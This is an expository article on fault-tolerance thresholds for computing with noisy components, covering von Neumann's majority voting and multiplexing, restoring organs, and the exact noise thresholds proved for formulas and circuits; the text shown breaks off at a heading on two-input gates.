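# Fault-tolerance thresholds: reliable computation from unreliable parts, from noisy gates to layers of AI delegation

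## What a reliability threshold is

A fault-tolerance threshold is a critical error rate for the parts of a computing system. If each part errs less often than the threshold, enough redundancy (extra copies, or an encoded form of the same information) can keep a computation of any length reliable. If the parts err more often, no arrangement of them can do this. A threshold theorem proves that such a rate exists for a particular kind of part and fault. The mathematician John von Neumann (1952) proved the first result of this kind in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, with both electrical relays and nerve cells in mind. Later work extended the idea to quantum computers and self-repairing networks, and the question of whether a threshold exists now arises for AI systems that delegate work to one another.

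### How small errors compound

Suppose a task takes n steps, each step fails independently with probability ε, and any failure spoils the result. All n steps succeed with probability (1 − ε)^n, which is close to e^(−εn) for small ε. If ε is 1%, a run of 100 steps succeeds 36.6% of the time, and a run of 1,000 steps succeeds about once in 23,000 attempts.

Better parts delay this decay but don't stop it. To finish 1,000 steps nine times out of ten, ε has to fall to about 0.01%, and to finish 10,000 steps as often, it has to be ten times smaller still. *Reliable Computation in the Presence of Noise* (Pippenger, 1986) shows that a network of L components fails with probability at most Lε, but this bound is no help once L exceeds 1/ε.

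The premise that one bad step spoils everything is often too harsh, since a bit flipped twice is right again. Von Neumann worked out this milder case for a memory cell that copies its own last output on every cycle, which amounts to a chain of relays passing on one bit. Let ρ be the probability that the bit is right after s relays. It is right after the next relay if it was right and the relay copied it, or if it was wrong and the relay flipped it back:

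ρ(s+1) = (1 − ε)ρ(s) + ε(1 − ρ(s)).

Subtracting ½ from both sides gives ρ(s+1) − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(ρ(s) − ½). Each relay therefore multiplies the bit's advantage over a coin toss by 1 − 2ε, so after L relays the bit's correlation with its source is (1 − 2ε)^L. The two kinds of decay compare as follows when ε is 1%.

| Steps or relays | Chance that every step succeeds | Correlation of a relayed bit with its source | Chance that the relayed bit is right |
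|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.4% | 0.82 | 90.9% |
| 100 | 36.6% | 0.13 | 56.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 0.0000000017 | 50.0000001% |

Von Neumann called the end state irrelevance, meaning that the output is correct 50% of the time and has lost all connection with the input. An output that was always wrong would still be useful, because one could invert it. Later processing cannot restore the lost connection. Sun (2025), in *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities*, explains the general rule that operations on a signal can destroy information about its source but never create it. A relay that receives only one damaged copy has no other copy to check it against.

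So the source has to send more than one copy. Scarlett (2021), in *Simple Coding Techniques for Many-Hop Relaying*, considers a source that sends a bit down a chain of relays over n time steps. Each relay chooses what to send next from everything it has received so far. Scarlett asks how large n must be for the last node to recover the bit with an error probability of at most one third.

### Gates, circuits and the meaning of "reliable"

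Most of the theory concerns gates. A gate takes a few bits and computes one output bit by a fixed rule, such as AND. Its fan-in is the number of inputs, and its fan-out is the number of places its output goes. A circuit is a network of gates without feedback, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. A formula is a circuit in which each gate's output is used only once, so the wiring forms a tree. Mathematicians like formulas because separate branches of a tree share no gates, so errors that reach a gate along separate branches are independent.

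In the standard noise model, every gate outputs the wrong bit with probability ε, the component error rate, independently of all the other gates. The gate's misbehaviour is called a fault, and the resulting wrong value, which may travel on through the circuit, is called an error. These faults are temporary, and Unger (2007), in *Noise threshold for universality of 2-input gates*, distinguishes them from gates that do not work at all. Only rates up to ½ need study, because a gate that is wrong more often than that computes the opposite function correctly more than half the time.

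Von Neumann adopted the independent model, though he considered it a simplification. He also described a version he thought much more realistic, in which faults depend on one another and on the state of the network, but the probability of a fault never exceeds ε in any state.

"Reliable" also has a technical meaning, which is weaker than the everyday one. Tan, Ho and Chuang (2024), in *Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence of noise*, call a circuit δ-reliable if its probability of error is at most δ on every input. For bits, δ can be any number below ½ that stays the same as circuits grow. The probability of error can't be zero because, as von Neumann pointed out, some last gate produces the output, and that gate fails with probability ε whatever happens before it.

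A fixed advantage over guessing is enough, though. *Reliable computation from contextual correlations* (2017) notes that a user can repeat the whole computation and take the majority answer, and the error probability then falls exponentially with the number of repetitions. If a circuit is right 60% of the time, the majority of 101 independent runs is wrong about 2% of the time. Repetition becomes impractical when the advantage shrinks with depth, because the number of runs needed grows as the inverse square of the advantage. The chain of 1,000 relays in the table would need roughly 10^17 runs.

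### Noisy channels and noisy computers

Engineers already had a theory of how to get reliability from unreliable parts when von Neumann lectured. In Claude Shannon's theory of communication, a sender encodes a message with redundancy, a noisy channel damages it, and a receiver decodes it. Only the channel is noisy, while the encoder and decoder work perfectly and can be as complex as the designer likes.

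Computation has no such protected place. Shannon (1958), in *Von Neumann's Contributions to Automata Theory*, saw an analogy between the two problems and also its limits. Repeating a calculation many times and voting on the result does not suffice, because the components that count the votes are also unreliable. One would then need votes on the votes, and so on, which he called a "Who will watch the watchman" situation. The majority of 101 runs above avoids this problem only because the user counts the votes without error. A vote-counter built from 1,000 gates, each with a 1% error rate, almost always has at least one fault during a count.

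MIT News reported in 2011 that the analysis of error-correcting codes had assumed error-free decoding circuits for more than 60 years. Without that assumption, communication has a threshold too. *Fault-tolerant Coding for Quantum Communication* (2020) proves that noisy encoders and decoders can get as close as desired to a quantum channel's usual capacity, as long as their gate error rate stays below a value that depends on the channel and on how close they need to get.

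A second difference would remain even with perfect encoders and decoders. A message should arrive unchanged, while a computation changes its data at every step, so the redundancy has to survive the operations. The information theorist Peter Elias asked whether noisy computation has a capacity as channels do, meaning a positive rate of useful bits per physical bit at which errors can still become negligible. Simon (2016), in *On the Capacity of Noisy Computations*, recounts the early answers, which were negative. For some operations, including AND, no positive rate works if the two operands are encoded separately and combined bit by bit. Researchers imposed those conditions to prevent the encoder from doing the computation itself. Simon obtains a capacity by letting the encoder handle the operands jointly, but this removes much of the original difficulty.

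### The general form of a threshold theorem

We can resolve the watchman problem by accepting that the correcting parts fail and asking whether they still remove more errors than they add. A restoring step is an operation that takes a set of copies, some of them wrong, and produces a set with fewer errors. Let η be the probability that any one copy is wrong before the step, and f(η) the probability afterwards. The step produces a wrong output when several of its inputs are wrong together, which is rare if η is small, or when its own parts fail, which happens at a rate of about ε.

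An example is f(η) = ε + 10η², where 10 is the number of pairs of errors that can defeat the step. With ε at 1%, copies that start with an error rate of 5% go to 3.5%, then 2.2%, 1.5% and 1.2%, and settle at about 1.13%. That value is a stable fixed point because f leaves it unchanged and moves nearby values towards it. The equation η = f(η) has a second solution at 8.9%, which is unstable. Copies that start anywhere below 8.9% settle at about 1.13% and stay there however many more steps the computation has, while copies that start above 8.9% get worse.

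If ε is 3%, the equation has no solution, because 1 − 40ε, the quantity under its square root, is negative for any ε above 2.5%. An error rate that starts at 3% rises to 3.9%, 4.5%, 5.0% and 5.5% in the first four rounds, and passes 50% on the twelfth. Because the early increases are small, a short test of a system just above its threshold could easily mislead.

Restoring steps on their own only store bits. To compute, a circuit has to alternate them with working steps, which carry out the computation but make errors more common. A two-input gate whose inputs are each wrong with probability η gives a wrong output with probability up to ε + 2η. With ε at 1%, this raises the error rate from 1.13% to about 3.3%, well inside the range from which restoring steps can recover. With ε at 2.4%, restoring steps hold the rate at 4% and can recover from anything below 6%, but a single working step may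 raise it to 10.4%. In this illustration, the threshold is 2.5% for guaranteed storage and just under 2.0% for guaranteed computation.

Tan and colleagues reduce von Neumann's method to the same two requirements. A designer must first find a denoising operation with at least two stable fixed points, one for each value a signal can have, and then find gates whose outputs stay close enough to the correct fixed point for denoising to return them to it. The denoising threshold is the error rate at which the first requirement fails, and the computation threshold cannot be higher.

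The low fixed point can never be below ε if a single wire carries the answer. Von Neumann removed this limit by carrying each bit on a bundle of wires and reading the value from the bundle as a whole. Modern theorems use the same approach. *Quantum error correction and fault tolerance* (2026) gives the quantum version, in which an arbitrarily long computation below the threshold can reach an arbitrarily low logical error rate, the error rate of the encoded data after correction. The overhead, or number of extra components, grows only slowly with the length of the computation.

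A map like f shows that one design works below a certain error rate, but a cleverer design might work above it. Establishing the threshold also requires a proof that no circuit that could be built from the given parts works above some error rate. Sun sets out one such argument, which follows the information about a single input along every path through the circuit and adds up what survives. If the two error rates differ, mathematicians can say only that the threshold lies between them.

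### What the theorems take for granted

A threshold is a number that depends on a set of assumptions, so applying it to a new system means checking that they hold. The first assumption is that errors are independent. If three copies are each wrong 1% of the time, independently, two or more are wrong about 0.03% of the time. But if a common cause also corrupts all the copies at once with probability 0.1%, the majority is wrong at least 0.1% of the time, however many copies there are. According to *The Fully Depolarizing Noise Conjecture for Entangled Physical States* (2026), concerns about correlated errors arose soon after the quantum threshold theorem was proved.

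Assuming that faults are independent is sufficient, but some theorems use a different assumption. *Classical Adversarial Fault-Tolerance and PCPs* (Anshu, Golowich and colleagues, 2026) shows how to convert any classical circuit into one that gives the right result even if an adversary picks which bits to corrupt at every time step. The theorem limits how many bits the adversary may corrupt, but the limit is high, almost proportional to the size of the machine.

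The copies must also carry the same value, as von Neumann's bounds for a three-input majority gate show. If the inputs ought to agree, an error has to be present on two of them to do damage, and the output can be more reliable than the inputs. If they carry unrelated values, the bound on the output error is ε + 3η, which is larger than η at every step, however good the parts. The layout of the copies matters too. Anshu and colleagues point out that simple repetition keeps each bit in a small part of the machine, where an adversary can wipe out every copy, so they encode all the bits jointly.

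There also has to be a known correct value. A gate's rule defines its correct output, and the design specifies that certain wires should carry the same value. However, a restoring step has no access to the correct value and moves the copies towards whatever value most of them already hold. In von Neumann's analysis, once more than half of the copies are wrong, the same mechanism that reduced errors drives the error rate to a stable value near 100%. If an input was wrong before it was copied, all the copies hold the same wrong value, and the restoring step can't detect the error.

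Faults must not spread too far before the circuit corrects them. A faulty gate with a fan-out of ten can put errors on ten wires at once, and if those wires all belong to the same group of copies, the group is lost. Anshu and colleagues limit this spread by using operations that act on each position of an encoded word separately, so an error in one position cannot spread to another position in the same word. Their correction procedure does mix positions, so they had to prove that it removes more errors than it introduces, even as new faults occur.

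The last condition is a supply of fresh resources at each step. Noise adds randomness, and correction has to move it somewhere. In 1996 Aharonov, Ben-Or and colleagues, in *Limitations of Noisy Reversible Computation*, studied circuits that receive all their bits at the start and cannot discard or replace any. Each noisy step leaves at most a fraction (1 − 2ε)² of the information in the system. With ε at 1%, a million bits hold less than one bit of information after 342 steps, and a trillion bits last only twice as long. An ordinary majority gate avoids this automatically because it takes in three bits and discards two. Quantum operations are reversible, so quantum designs have to add clean qubits (quantum bits) explicitly. *Reliable Quantum Computers* describes error recovery as flushing the accumulated disorder into these qubits.

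Time is a similar resource. *Fault-Tolerant Quantum Computation with Constant Overhead* (2013) adds that the machine must work on many parts in parallel, because qubits left waiting too long gather more errors than the code can correct. Occasionally, noise helps. *The Fundamental Memory Ceiling of Noisy Quantum Reservoirs* (2026) cites a result on amplitude damping, a kind of noise in which idle qubits relax towards their lowest-energy state. The machine can reuse these relaxed qubits as clean ones, so even with no other source of clean qubits it can keep computing for a time exponential in its number of qubits.

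## Von Neumann's majority voting and multiplexing

Von Neumann gave five lectures on unreliable components at the California Institute of Technology in January 1952. R. S. Pierce took notes, which von Neumann revised and published in 1956 in *Automata Studies*, edited by Shannon and John McCarthy. The lectures describe two methods for controlling errors. In triplication, each result is decided by a majority vote among the outputs of three copies of a circuit. Von Neumann proved that this works, but it needs impractically many gates. In multiplexing, thousands of wires carry each bit. This needs far fewer gates and can make the final error rate as small as the designer likes, but his proof had a gap. Von Neumann called his own treatment of error "unsatisfactory and ad hoc" and thought that error needed a thermodynamical theory.

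### How much a majority vote improves

Both methods depend on the behaviour of a single majority gate, which takes three bits and outputs the value that at least two of them share. Suppose the three inputs ought to carry the same value, and each is wrong with probability η, independently of the others. One particular pair is wrong and the third input right with probability η²(1 − η). There are three such pairs, and all three inputs are wrong together with probability η³. The chance that the majority is wrong is therefore

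Θ = 3η²(1 − η) + η³ = 3η² − 2η³.

The gate itself has a fault with probability ε, which flips its output. So the output is wrong if the majority is wrong and the gate works, or if the majority is right and the gate has a fault:

η* = (1 − ε)Θ + ε(1 − Θ) = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

The vote helps only if η* is smaller than η. To see when that happens, it is easiest to follow the advantage over a coin toss, as with the chain of relays. Writing x for ½ − η turns the formula into

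x* = (1 − 2ε)(3x/2 − 2x³).

When x is small, the cubic term hardly matters. The vote multiplies the advantage by 3/2, and the gate's own noise multiplies it by 1 − 2ε, the same factor as for a relay. The two effects cancel when 1 − 2ε = 2/3, or ε = 1/6. If ε is 1/6 or more, the gain from voting at most offsets the gate's noise, and the cubic term reduces the advantage further, so the output is less reliable than the inputs for every η below ½.

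Below 1/6 the map has three fixed points. One is always η = ½, and the other two are

η = ½(1 ± √((1 − 6ε)/(1 − 2ε))).

The lower fixed point, η₀, is roughly ε + 3ε² when ε is small. It is stable, and every starting error rate below ½ leads to it. The upper one, 1 − η₀, is where the error rate settles if most copies start out wrong. As ε rises to 1/6, the two outer points merge with the one at ½, and the gate can no longer hold two distinct values.

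In the first round, if η is 0.3, then 3η² − 2η³ = 0.27 − 0.054 = 0.216. The output error rate is 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.216 = 0.244 with ε = 0.05, and 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.216 = 0.330 with ε = 0.2. Feeding each result back into the formula gives the following error rates.

| Round of voting | Error rate when ε = 0.05 | Error rate when ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| 1 | 0.244 | 0.330 |
| 2 | 0.185 | 0.353 |
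| 3 | 0.131 | 0.371 |
| 4 | 0.092 | 0.387 |
| 5 | 0.072 | 0.400 |
| 6 | 0.063 | 0.411 |
| 8 | 0.059 | 0.429 |
| 20 | 0.059 | 0.481 |

With the better gates, the error rate settles at 5.9%, slightly above the error rate of a single gate. With the worse gates, it drifts to 50% even if the copies start out perfect, reaching 20%, 26% and 30% after the first, second and third rounds.

A gate error rate below 1/6 does not guarantee good results. Von Neumann noted that gates with an error rate of 8% hold a bit at an error rate of about 10%. At a gate error rate of 16%, by the same formula, the bit would be wrong 38% of the time. It would stay correlated with its original value forever, but a user would need many repetitions to recover that value.

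The limit of 1/6 is also specific to votes among three. Sun extends the calculation to larger majority gates. A vote among five multiplies a small advantage by 1.875, which raises the limit to 23.3% if the larger gate fails no more often than the smaller one.

### Triplication

The calculation so far covers only storage. Most gates in a real computation combine different values, and for these gates the bound is ε + 3η. Von Neumann's proof therefore alternates votes with working gates and builds the reliable circuit one layer at a time.

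Suppose a designer already has a reliable version of everything except the last layer, and each of its outputs is wrong with probability at most η₁. The designer makes three separate copies of this version and puts a majority gate on each output. The inputs to each vote ought to agree, so the vote brings the error rate down to at most

f = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η₁² − 2η₁³).

The working gates of the last layer then combine the results of the votes, which raises the bound to ε + 3f. If this is no higher than η₁, the new circuit is as reliable as the one the designer started with, and the same step can add another layer. Written out, the condition is

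4ε + 3(1 − 2ε)(3η₁² − 2η₁³) ≤ η₁.

Dropping the smaller terms leaves 4ε + 9η₁² ≤ η₁. This quadratic has a solution only if ε is at most 1/144, or 0.69%. Von Neumann found that the full cubic allows any ε below 0.73%, and η₁ is 6% at that limit. An output error of 2% requires a gate error rate of 0.41%.

The 0.73% bound is more than twenty times stricter than 1/6 because a single vote must correct the errors from a working gate, which may triple the error rate. Von Neumann did not treat 0.73% as an absolute limit, since a designer can relax it by voting several times after each working layer. In a 1986 lecture, Pippenger analyzed a version of this scheme using gates that output the minority value of three inputs. One correcting layer per working layer is enough for error rates up to about 1.6%, and extra correcting layers raise the limit to about 9.5%. His limit stays below 1/6 partly because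 he assumes less about the faults. A gate's chance of failing may depend on what other gates do, and the calculation ignores the benefit of faults that happen to correct a wrong value.

Triplication makes the circuit grow exponentially with depth. The three copies that vote must not share any gates, because a fault in a shared gate would damage several votes at once. Each copy therefore needs its own complete set of earlier layers, which are themselves triplicated. Every added layer roughly triples the circuit, so a computation of depth μ needs about 3^μ gates. Von Neumann considered a depth of 160 unremarkable for an ordinary calculation, but it would require about 3^160, or 2 × 10^76, gates, which he put somewhat above the number of electrons in the universe. Shannon concluded that the method was of logical importance only.

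### Multiplexing

Multiplexing also removes the limit that the last gate sets on the reliability of a single output wire. It carries each bit on a bundle of N lines, and the designer chooses a cut-off Δ below ½. The bundle represents 1 if at least (1 − Δ)N of its lines carry a 1, and 0 if at most ΔN do. Anything in between counts as a malfunction.

To compute with bundles, the designer replaces each gate with N copies working in parallel. Von Neumann called this group an executive organ, "organ" being his word for a component. The first copy takes the first line of every input bundle and drives the first line of the output bundle, the second copy does the same with the second lines, and so on. If nearly all the input lines are right, nearly all the output lines will be right too.

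However, errors build up even when the gates are perfect. Von Neumann's example is a majority operation on three bundles of five lines. Two bundles represent 1, each with four lines carrying a 1, and the third represents 0, with all its lines carrying a 0. The output should represent 1. Since the third bundle supplies only 0s, an output line carries a 1 only if both of the other bundles carry a 1 in that position. If their wrong lines are in different positions, only three of the five output lines are right. The proportion of wrong lines has doubled from one fifth to two fifths, and a few more such operations would make the bundle unreadable.

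Each executive organ therefore needs a restoring organ after it, a circuit that restores the whole bundle. The majority version splits every line into three, rearranges the 3N lines, and feeds them in threes into N majority gates. If a fraction α of the lines is wrong beforehand, about 3α² − 2α³ is wrong afterwards, so perfect gates would reduce 10% to 2.8%. The formula is the same as for a single vote, but α is the fraction of wrong lines in a bundle, whereas η was the probability of error on one wire. With imperfect gates, the aim is more modest. *Probabilistic cellular automata with Andrei Toom* (2023) describes a restoring organ that brings the fraction of wrong lines below 2ε if it starts below 5ε.

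Without the rearrangement, or permutation, the three copies of a line would all go into the same majority gate, which would reproduce the line's value, right or wrong. The permutation sends the copies to different gates, so each gate compares lines from different parts of the bundle. The formula also assumes that errors on those lines are independent. The wiring has to keep the errors close to independent through every later stage of the computation, even though the lines increasingly depend on the same earlier lines.

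Von Neumann did the full calculation for NAND gates, which output 0 only when both inputs are 1 and can be combined to build any circuit. To restore a bundle, the designer feeds two rearranged copies of it into a row of N NAND gates. If a fraction α of the lines carries a 1 beforehand, a fraction 1 − α² does so afterwards. This inverts the bundle, so a second row inverts it back, and the two rows together change α to 2α² − α⁴. Bundles with fewer than 61.8% ones move towards all 0s, and those with more move towards all 1s. The dividing line is not at 50% because a NAND gate treats 0 and 1 differently, but bundles that start close to all 0s or all 1s still move in the right direction.

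Every gate of the original circuit thus becomes three rows of N gates, one to compute and two to restore. When the gates have faults, a row whose input bundles have fractions a and b of ones produces, on average, a fraction

ε + (1 − 2ε)(1 − ab).

Von Neumann gave only the results of his calculation, but this formula is enough to reproduce the main ones. The best cut-off is 7%, so a bundle represents 1 if at least 93% of its lines carry a 1, and 0 if at most 7% do. Suppose ε = 0.5% and both input bundles are at exactly 93%, the worst state that still counts as 1. The executive row then produces 13.9% ones, the first restoring row turns this into 97.6%, and the second brings it to 5.2%. The output should represent 0, so 5.2% of its lines are wrong, down from 7% in the inputs, and the next operation starts with fewer errors.

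With ε = 1.07%, the same three rows end at 7.0%, leaving no margin. This matches von Neumann's limit of 1.07%. When ε is at or above that limit, the risk of a malfunction stays above some fixed value however many lines the bundles have. The limit is specific to this arrangement of gates. Tan and colleagues list it beside the exact threshold of about 8.9% that Evans and Pippenger later proved for formulas of NAND gates.

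### The size of the bundles

Below the limit, only chance fluctuations can cause a malfunction, and these shrink as bundles grow. In the example with ε = 0.5%, the output has 5.2% ones on average and the cut-off is 7%. This gap of 1.8 percentage points is about two standard deviations with 1,000 lines and about six with 10,000. Von Neumann's estimates of the chance of a malfunction in one multiplexed operation appear below, beside values the editor of a 2010 edition recalculated from his formula.

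| Lines per bundle | Von Neumann's estimate | Recalculated value |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.7 × 10^-2 | 3.0 × 10^-2 |
| 3,000 | 2.5 × 10^-4 | 3.7 × 10^-4 |
| 5,000 | 4.0 × 10^-6 | 6.1 × 10^-6 |
| 10,000 | 1.6 × 10^-10 | 2.9 × 10^-10 |
| 20,000 | 2.8 × 10^-19 | 9.2 × 10^-19 |
| 25,000 | 1.2 × 10^-23 | 5.5 × 10^-23 |

The two sets of values differ by at most a factor of five, which matters little because they span more than twenty powers of ten. The editor guesses that von Neumann did the arithmetic in his head in a minute or two.

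The first rows show that with a thousand lines per bundle, a multiplexed operation malfunctions 2.7% of the time, which is worse than a single gate with an error rate of 0.5%. Multiplexing helps only with several thousand lines per bundle, and the benefit then grows very fast as lines are added.

Von Neumann applied the table to a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes, each of which operates once every 5 microseconds. To run for 8 hours between errors, the tubes must operate 1.4 × 10^13 times, so the chance of a malfunction per operation has to be about 7 × 10^-14. Interpolating in the table gives bundles of 14,000 lines. Each tube becomes three rows of 14,000 tubes, so the multiplexed machine would need about 105 million tubes. Increasing the bundles by a quarter, to 17,500 lines, would make it 1,600 times more reliable.

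He also applied the calculation to the human nervous system, assuming 10^13 components that each operate ten times a second and no serious error in 10,000 years. These assumptions require about 28,000 lines per bundle. The figure falls to 23,000 if the 10^13 components already include the redundant ones, and to 19,000 if one serious error every six months is acceptable. Every case he considered therefore needs bundles of around 20,000 lines. Shannon put the redundancy at 60,000 to 1, which matches three rows of 20,000 gates.

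The required size varies so little because the chance of a malfunction falls exponentially with N. A computation with a thousand times as many operations needs only about 3,500 more lines per bundle, whereas under triplication a few extra layers multiply the size of the whole circuit many times. Von Neumann still judged multiplexing impractical for the technology of his day. He thought the size was reasonable for something built from parts as small as neurons, but he doubted that the brain works this way. Nerves seem to carry quantities in the frequency of their pulses, and a chain of neural operations from sensation to movement seems much shorter than a computer's.

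### What von Neumann left unproved

The calculation treats the lines that meet at each gate as a fresh random sample from the bundle, but a real machine has fixed wiring. In the main argument, von Neumann said only that most complicated permutations of the lines should work. He returned to the question near the end of the lectures and showed what could go wrong with a memory made from a NAND gate whose output is connected back to its inputs. The gate outputs 1 and 0 alternately, and it stores a bit by whether the 1s fall on even or odd steps. A fault flips the stored bit, which then stays wrong until the next fault.

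Without a permutation, a bundle of such gates is N separate memories whose contents are never compared. With ε = 0.5%, about 7% of them would be wrong after 15 steps, regardless of N. Gacs (1989), in *Self correcting two dimensional arrays*, concludes more generally that a machine made entirely of unreliable parts needs massive parallelism to maintain what it stores.

Von Neumann stated the gap as a precise problem, which was to find a cut-off, a positive gate error rate and a permutation that let a bundle of this kind keep its bit for s steps with any desired probability of success. The bundle size N may grow only in proportion to log(s/δ), where δ is the allowed failure probability. He expected a cut-off of 7% and an error rate of 0.5% to work, with a constant of proportionality of about 500.

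He also proposed a specific permutation for when N is a power of two. Each line has a binary label, and the permutation moves the label's last digit to the front. With eight lines, the line labelled 001 goes to position 100. He thought this should meet the requirements but did not prove it. According to Pippenger's 1986 lecture, von Neumann's argument that the number of gates needs to grow only by a logarithmic factor was also heuristic, and Dobrushin and Ortyukov later gave a rigorous proof. Explicit designs for restoring organs that don't rely on random permutations also came later, according to *Probabilistic cellular automata with Andrei Toom*.

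Von Neumann did not extend the calculation to more realistic faults either. A NAND gate may fail more often on some inputs than on others, its error rate may change with age or surroundings, and no two components are exactly alike. He suggested finding the range of conditions in which all the components work well enough and redoing the statistical analysis for that range.

The largest question von Neumann left open was whether 1/6 limits every construction from three-input gates. He had shown that a majority gate with that error rate or higher can't produce an output more reliable than its inputs, even in the most favourable case. A circuit might still succeed by using other gates or unfamiliar wiring. Evans and Schulman (2003), in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise of k-Input Gates for Reliable Computation*, say that the majority gate's failure suggested a general limit to him, but nobody proved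 until 1988 that any limit below ½ exists.

Pippenger gave that proof in *Reliable Computation by Formulas in the Presence of Noise* (1988), which explains why the question is hard. A proof has to cover every way of connecting the gates, including circuits that work only because of the noise and would give wrong answers without it. Such circuits are a serious possibility, since algorithms that make random choices seem to be more powerful than those that don't. For formulas made of three-input gates, Pippenger showed only that reliable computation is impossible at error rates of 1/3 or more. The question remained open for rates between 1/6 and 1/3 until 1991, when Hajek and Weller proved that 1/6 is the exact threshold for such formulas.

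## How much gate noise can be tolerated, and what redundancy costs

Gates with five or more inputs can tolerate error rates above Hajek and Weller's limit of 1/6. For circuits in general, mathematicians know only a range in which the threshold lies. Below the threshold, making a computation reliable usually multiplies the number of gates by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the computation's size, and for some functions no design can avoid this increase.

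### How noise cuts an input off from the output

An impossibility proof needs a quantity that every noisy gate reduces, whatever it computes. Evans and Schulman (1999), in *Signal propagation and noisy circuits*, used the information a wire carries about a single input bit.

Take a function that depends on n input bits, and choose one of them, x. Since the function depends on x, there is a way to fix the other bits so that the correct output is either x or its opposite. The circuit then has to carry one bit from x to the output. Let x be a fair coin toss. In the version of the proof that Sun works out, an output that is wrong with probability at most δ must contain at least Δ bits of information about x, where

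Δ = 1 − h(δ) and h(δ) = −δ log₂ δ − (1 − δ) log₂(1 − δ).

For an error probability of 10%, Δ is 0.53 bits.

A gate with error rate ε passes on at most a fraction (1 − 2ε)² of the information about x in its inputs. The factor is squared because noise multiplies the signal's correlation with x by 1 − 2ε, and the information in a weak signal is proportional to the square of that correlation. A path through L gates can therefore deliver at most (1 − 2ε)^(2L) bits. If several paths lead from x to the output, the total information is at most the sum of the bounds for each path, even when the paths share gates.

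These sums must total at least nΔ over all n inputs. Each layer of gates multiplies the number of paths by at most the fan-in, k, and each path's contribution by (1 − 2ε)². The paths' combined contribution can therefore grow with depth only if k(1 − 2ε)² exceeds 1, which is also the Kesten–Stigum condition for recovering a bit sent down a noisy tree.

If the product is 1 or less, all n inputs together deliver at most one bit, so at least one of them delivers no more than 1/n. With three-input gates and ε at 25%, the product is 0.75. Any circuit for a function of 100 variables is then wrong at least 44% of the time on some input, and for 10,000 variables the figure is 49.4%. Setting the product to 1 gives an upper bound on the noise that any circuit can survive:

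ε = ½ − 1/(2√k).

For three-input gates, this limit is 21.1%. Pippenger's 1988 limit of 1/3 for formulas was the three-input case of ½ − 1/(2k), which corresponds to a loss of 1 − 2ε at each gate instead of (1 − 2ε)². *Strong Data-Processing Inequalities and their Applications to Reliable Computation* (Yang, 2024) recounts that Feder extended Pippenger's bound to circuits in 1989, using ideas from percolation theory (the study of when a random network stays connected).

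Even when the product exceeds 1, noise forces circuits to be deeper. The depth must be at least log(nΔ)/log(k(1 − 2ε)²), whereas a noiseless circuit can connect n inputs to its output in log n/log k layers. For three-input gates and large n, noise raises the minimum depth by 4% when ε is 1% and by 68% when ε is 10%. At 20%, the minimum is about 14 times the noiseless depth. Sun explains that depth helps, even though every gate on a path loses information, because a deeper circuit has more paths, and these can make up for the loss.

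### Exact thresholds for formulas

Computation might already fail at lower error rates than this bound, and for formulas it does. Evans and Schulman proved in 2003 that for odd k the exact threshold is

β_k = ½ − 2^(k−2) / (k · C(k−1, (k−1)/2)),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a.

The formula comes from a vote among k copies, each only slightly better than a coin toss. One copy decides the vote when the other k − 1 are tied, which happens with probability C(k−1, (k−1)/2)/2^(k−1). Any of the k copies can be decisive, so the vote multiplies a small advantage by k times that probability. As with three inputs, the threshold is the error rate at which the gate's own noise cancels this gain. For k = 3, the fraction in the formula is 2/(3 × 2), or 1/3, which gives β₃ = 1/6. For k = 5, it is 8/(5 × 6), or 4/15, which gives β₅ = 7/30, or 23.3%.

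| Inputs per gate | Exact threshold for formulas | Upper bound for all circuits | Upper bound before Evans and Schulman |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.9% | 14.6% | 25.0% |
| 3 | 16.7% | 21.1% | 33.3% |
| 5 | 23.3% | 27.6% | 40.0% |
| 7 | 27.1% | 31.1% | 42.9% |
| 101 | 43.8% | 45.0% | 49.5% |

Wide gates tolerate so much noise because they can vote, but when a gate is computing instead of voting, each extra input is another place for errors to enter. *Universal Construction and Exact Self-Reproduction in Ternary McCulloch-Pitts Networks* (2026) gives an example from a network that copies every unit r times but has no restoring steps. Consider an OR unit that reads r copies of each of 256 inputs and outputs 1 if it counts more than r/2 ones. When all the inputs should be 0, faults produce about 256rε false ones. This exceeds r/2 once ε is above 1/512, or about 0.2%, and adding copies then makes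 the wrong output more likely.

### Why memory is the bottleneck

Evans and Schulman's 2003 proof shows why β_k, whose formula describes how well a vote can hold a bit, also limits computation. In a formula for a function of more than k^(L−1) variables, at least one variable has to pass through L or more gates on every route to the output. Fixing the other variables turns the formula into a memory that has to hold that variable's value for L steps.

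They then show that, at or above the threshold, no k-input gate preserves a bit better than a majority gate does. The proof plots each wire as a point in a square, whose coordinates are the probability that the wire carries a 1 when x is 0 and the probability that it carries a 0 when x is 1. On one diagonal, the wire's value is independent of x. Every gate confines its output to a narrower band around that diagonal, and the band's width approaches zero as layers are added.

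With three-input gates and ε at 20%, this means any formula for a function of 10 variables is wrong at least 30% of the time on some input. For a function of 20,000 variables, the minimum is 42%. The information argument can't rule out reliable computation here, because 3 × 0.6² is 1.08, which is above 1.

Below the threshold, being able to preserve a bit is also enough for computation. A gate that performs a computation step only needs to give the correct output slightly more than half the time, because the designer can add as many rounds of voting after it as necessary.

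Shutty, Wootters and Hayden (2020) turned this connection into a general theorem in *Tight Limits on Nonlocality from Nontrivial Communication Complexity*. They define an amplifier as a circuit that takes independent bits with a slight bias and outputs a bit with a larger bias. A set of gates can compute reliably if and only if one can build from it both an amplifier and a NOT gate that is right more than half the time. The theorem covers circuits as well as formulas, provided the designer may choose among circuits at random. The reliable version is deeper by only a constant factor.

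Their main example has AND gates with error rate ε and perfect XOR gates, which output 1 when their two inputs differ. The threshold is again 1/6. Three bits a, b and c have the majority value

((a XOR c) AND (a XOR b)) XOR a,

because the expression reduces to b AND c when a is 0, and to b OR c when a is 1. The vote uses a single AND gate, so it fails exactly as often as that gate does, and von Neumann's calculation applies. The harder part of their proof shows that no other formula of these gates does better. They came to the problem from quantum mechanics, where noisy AND gates of this kind represent hypothetical correlations stronger than quantum theory allows.

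### Gates with two inputs

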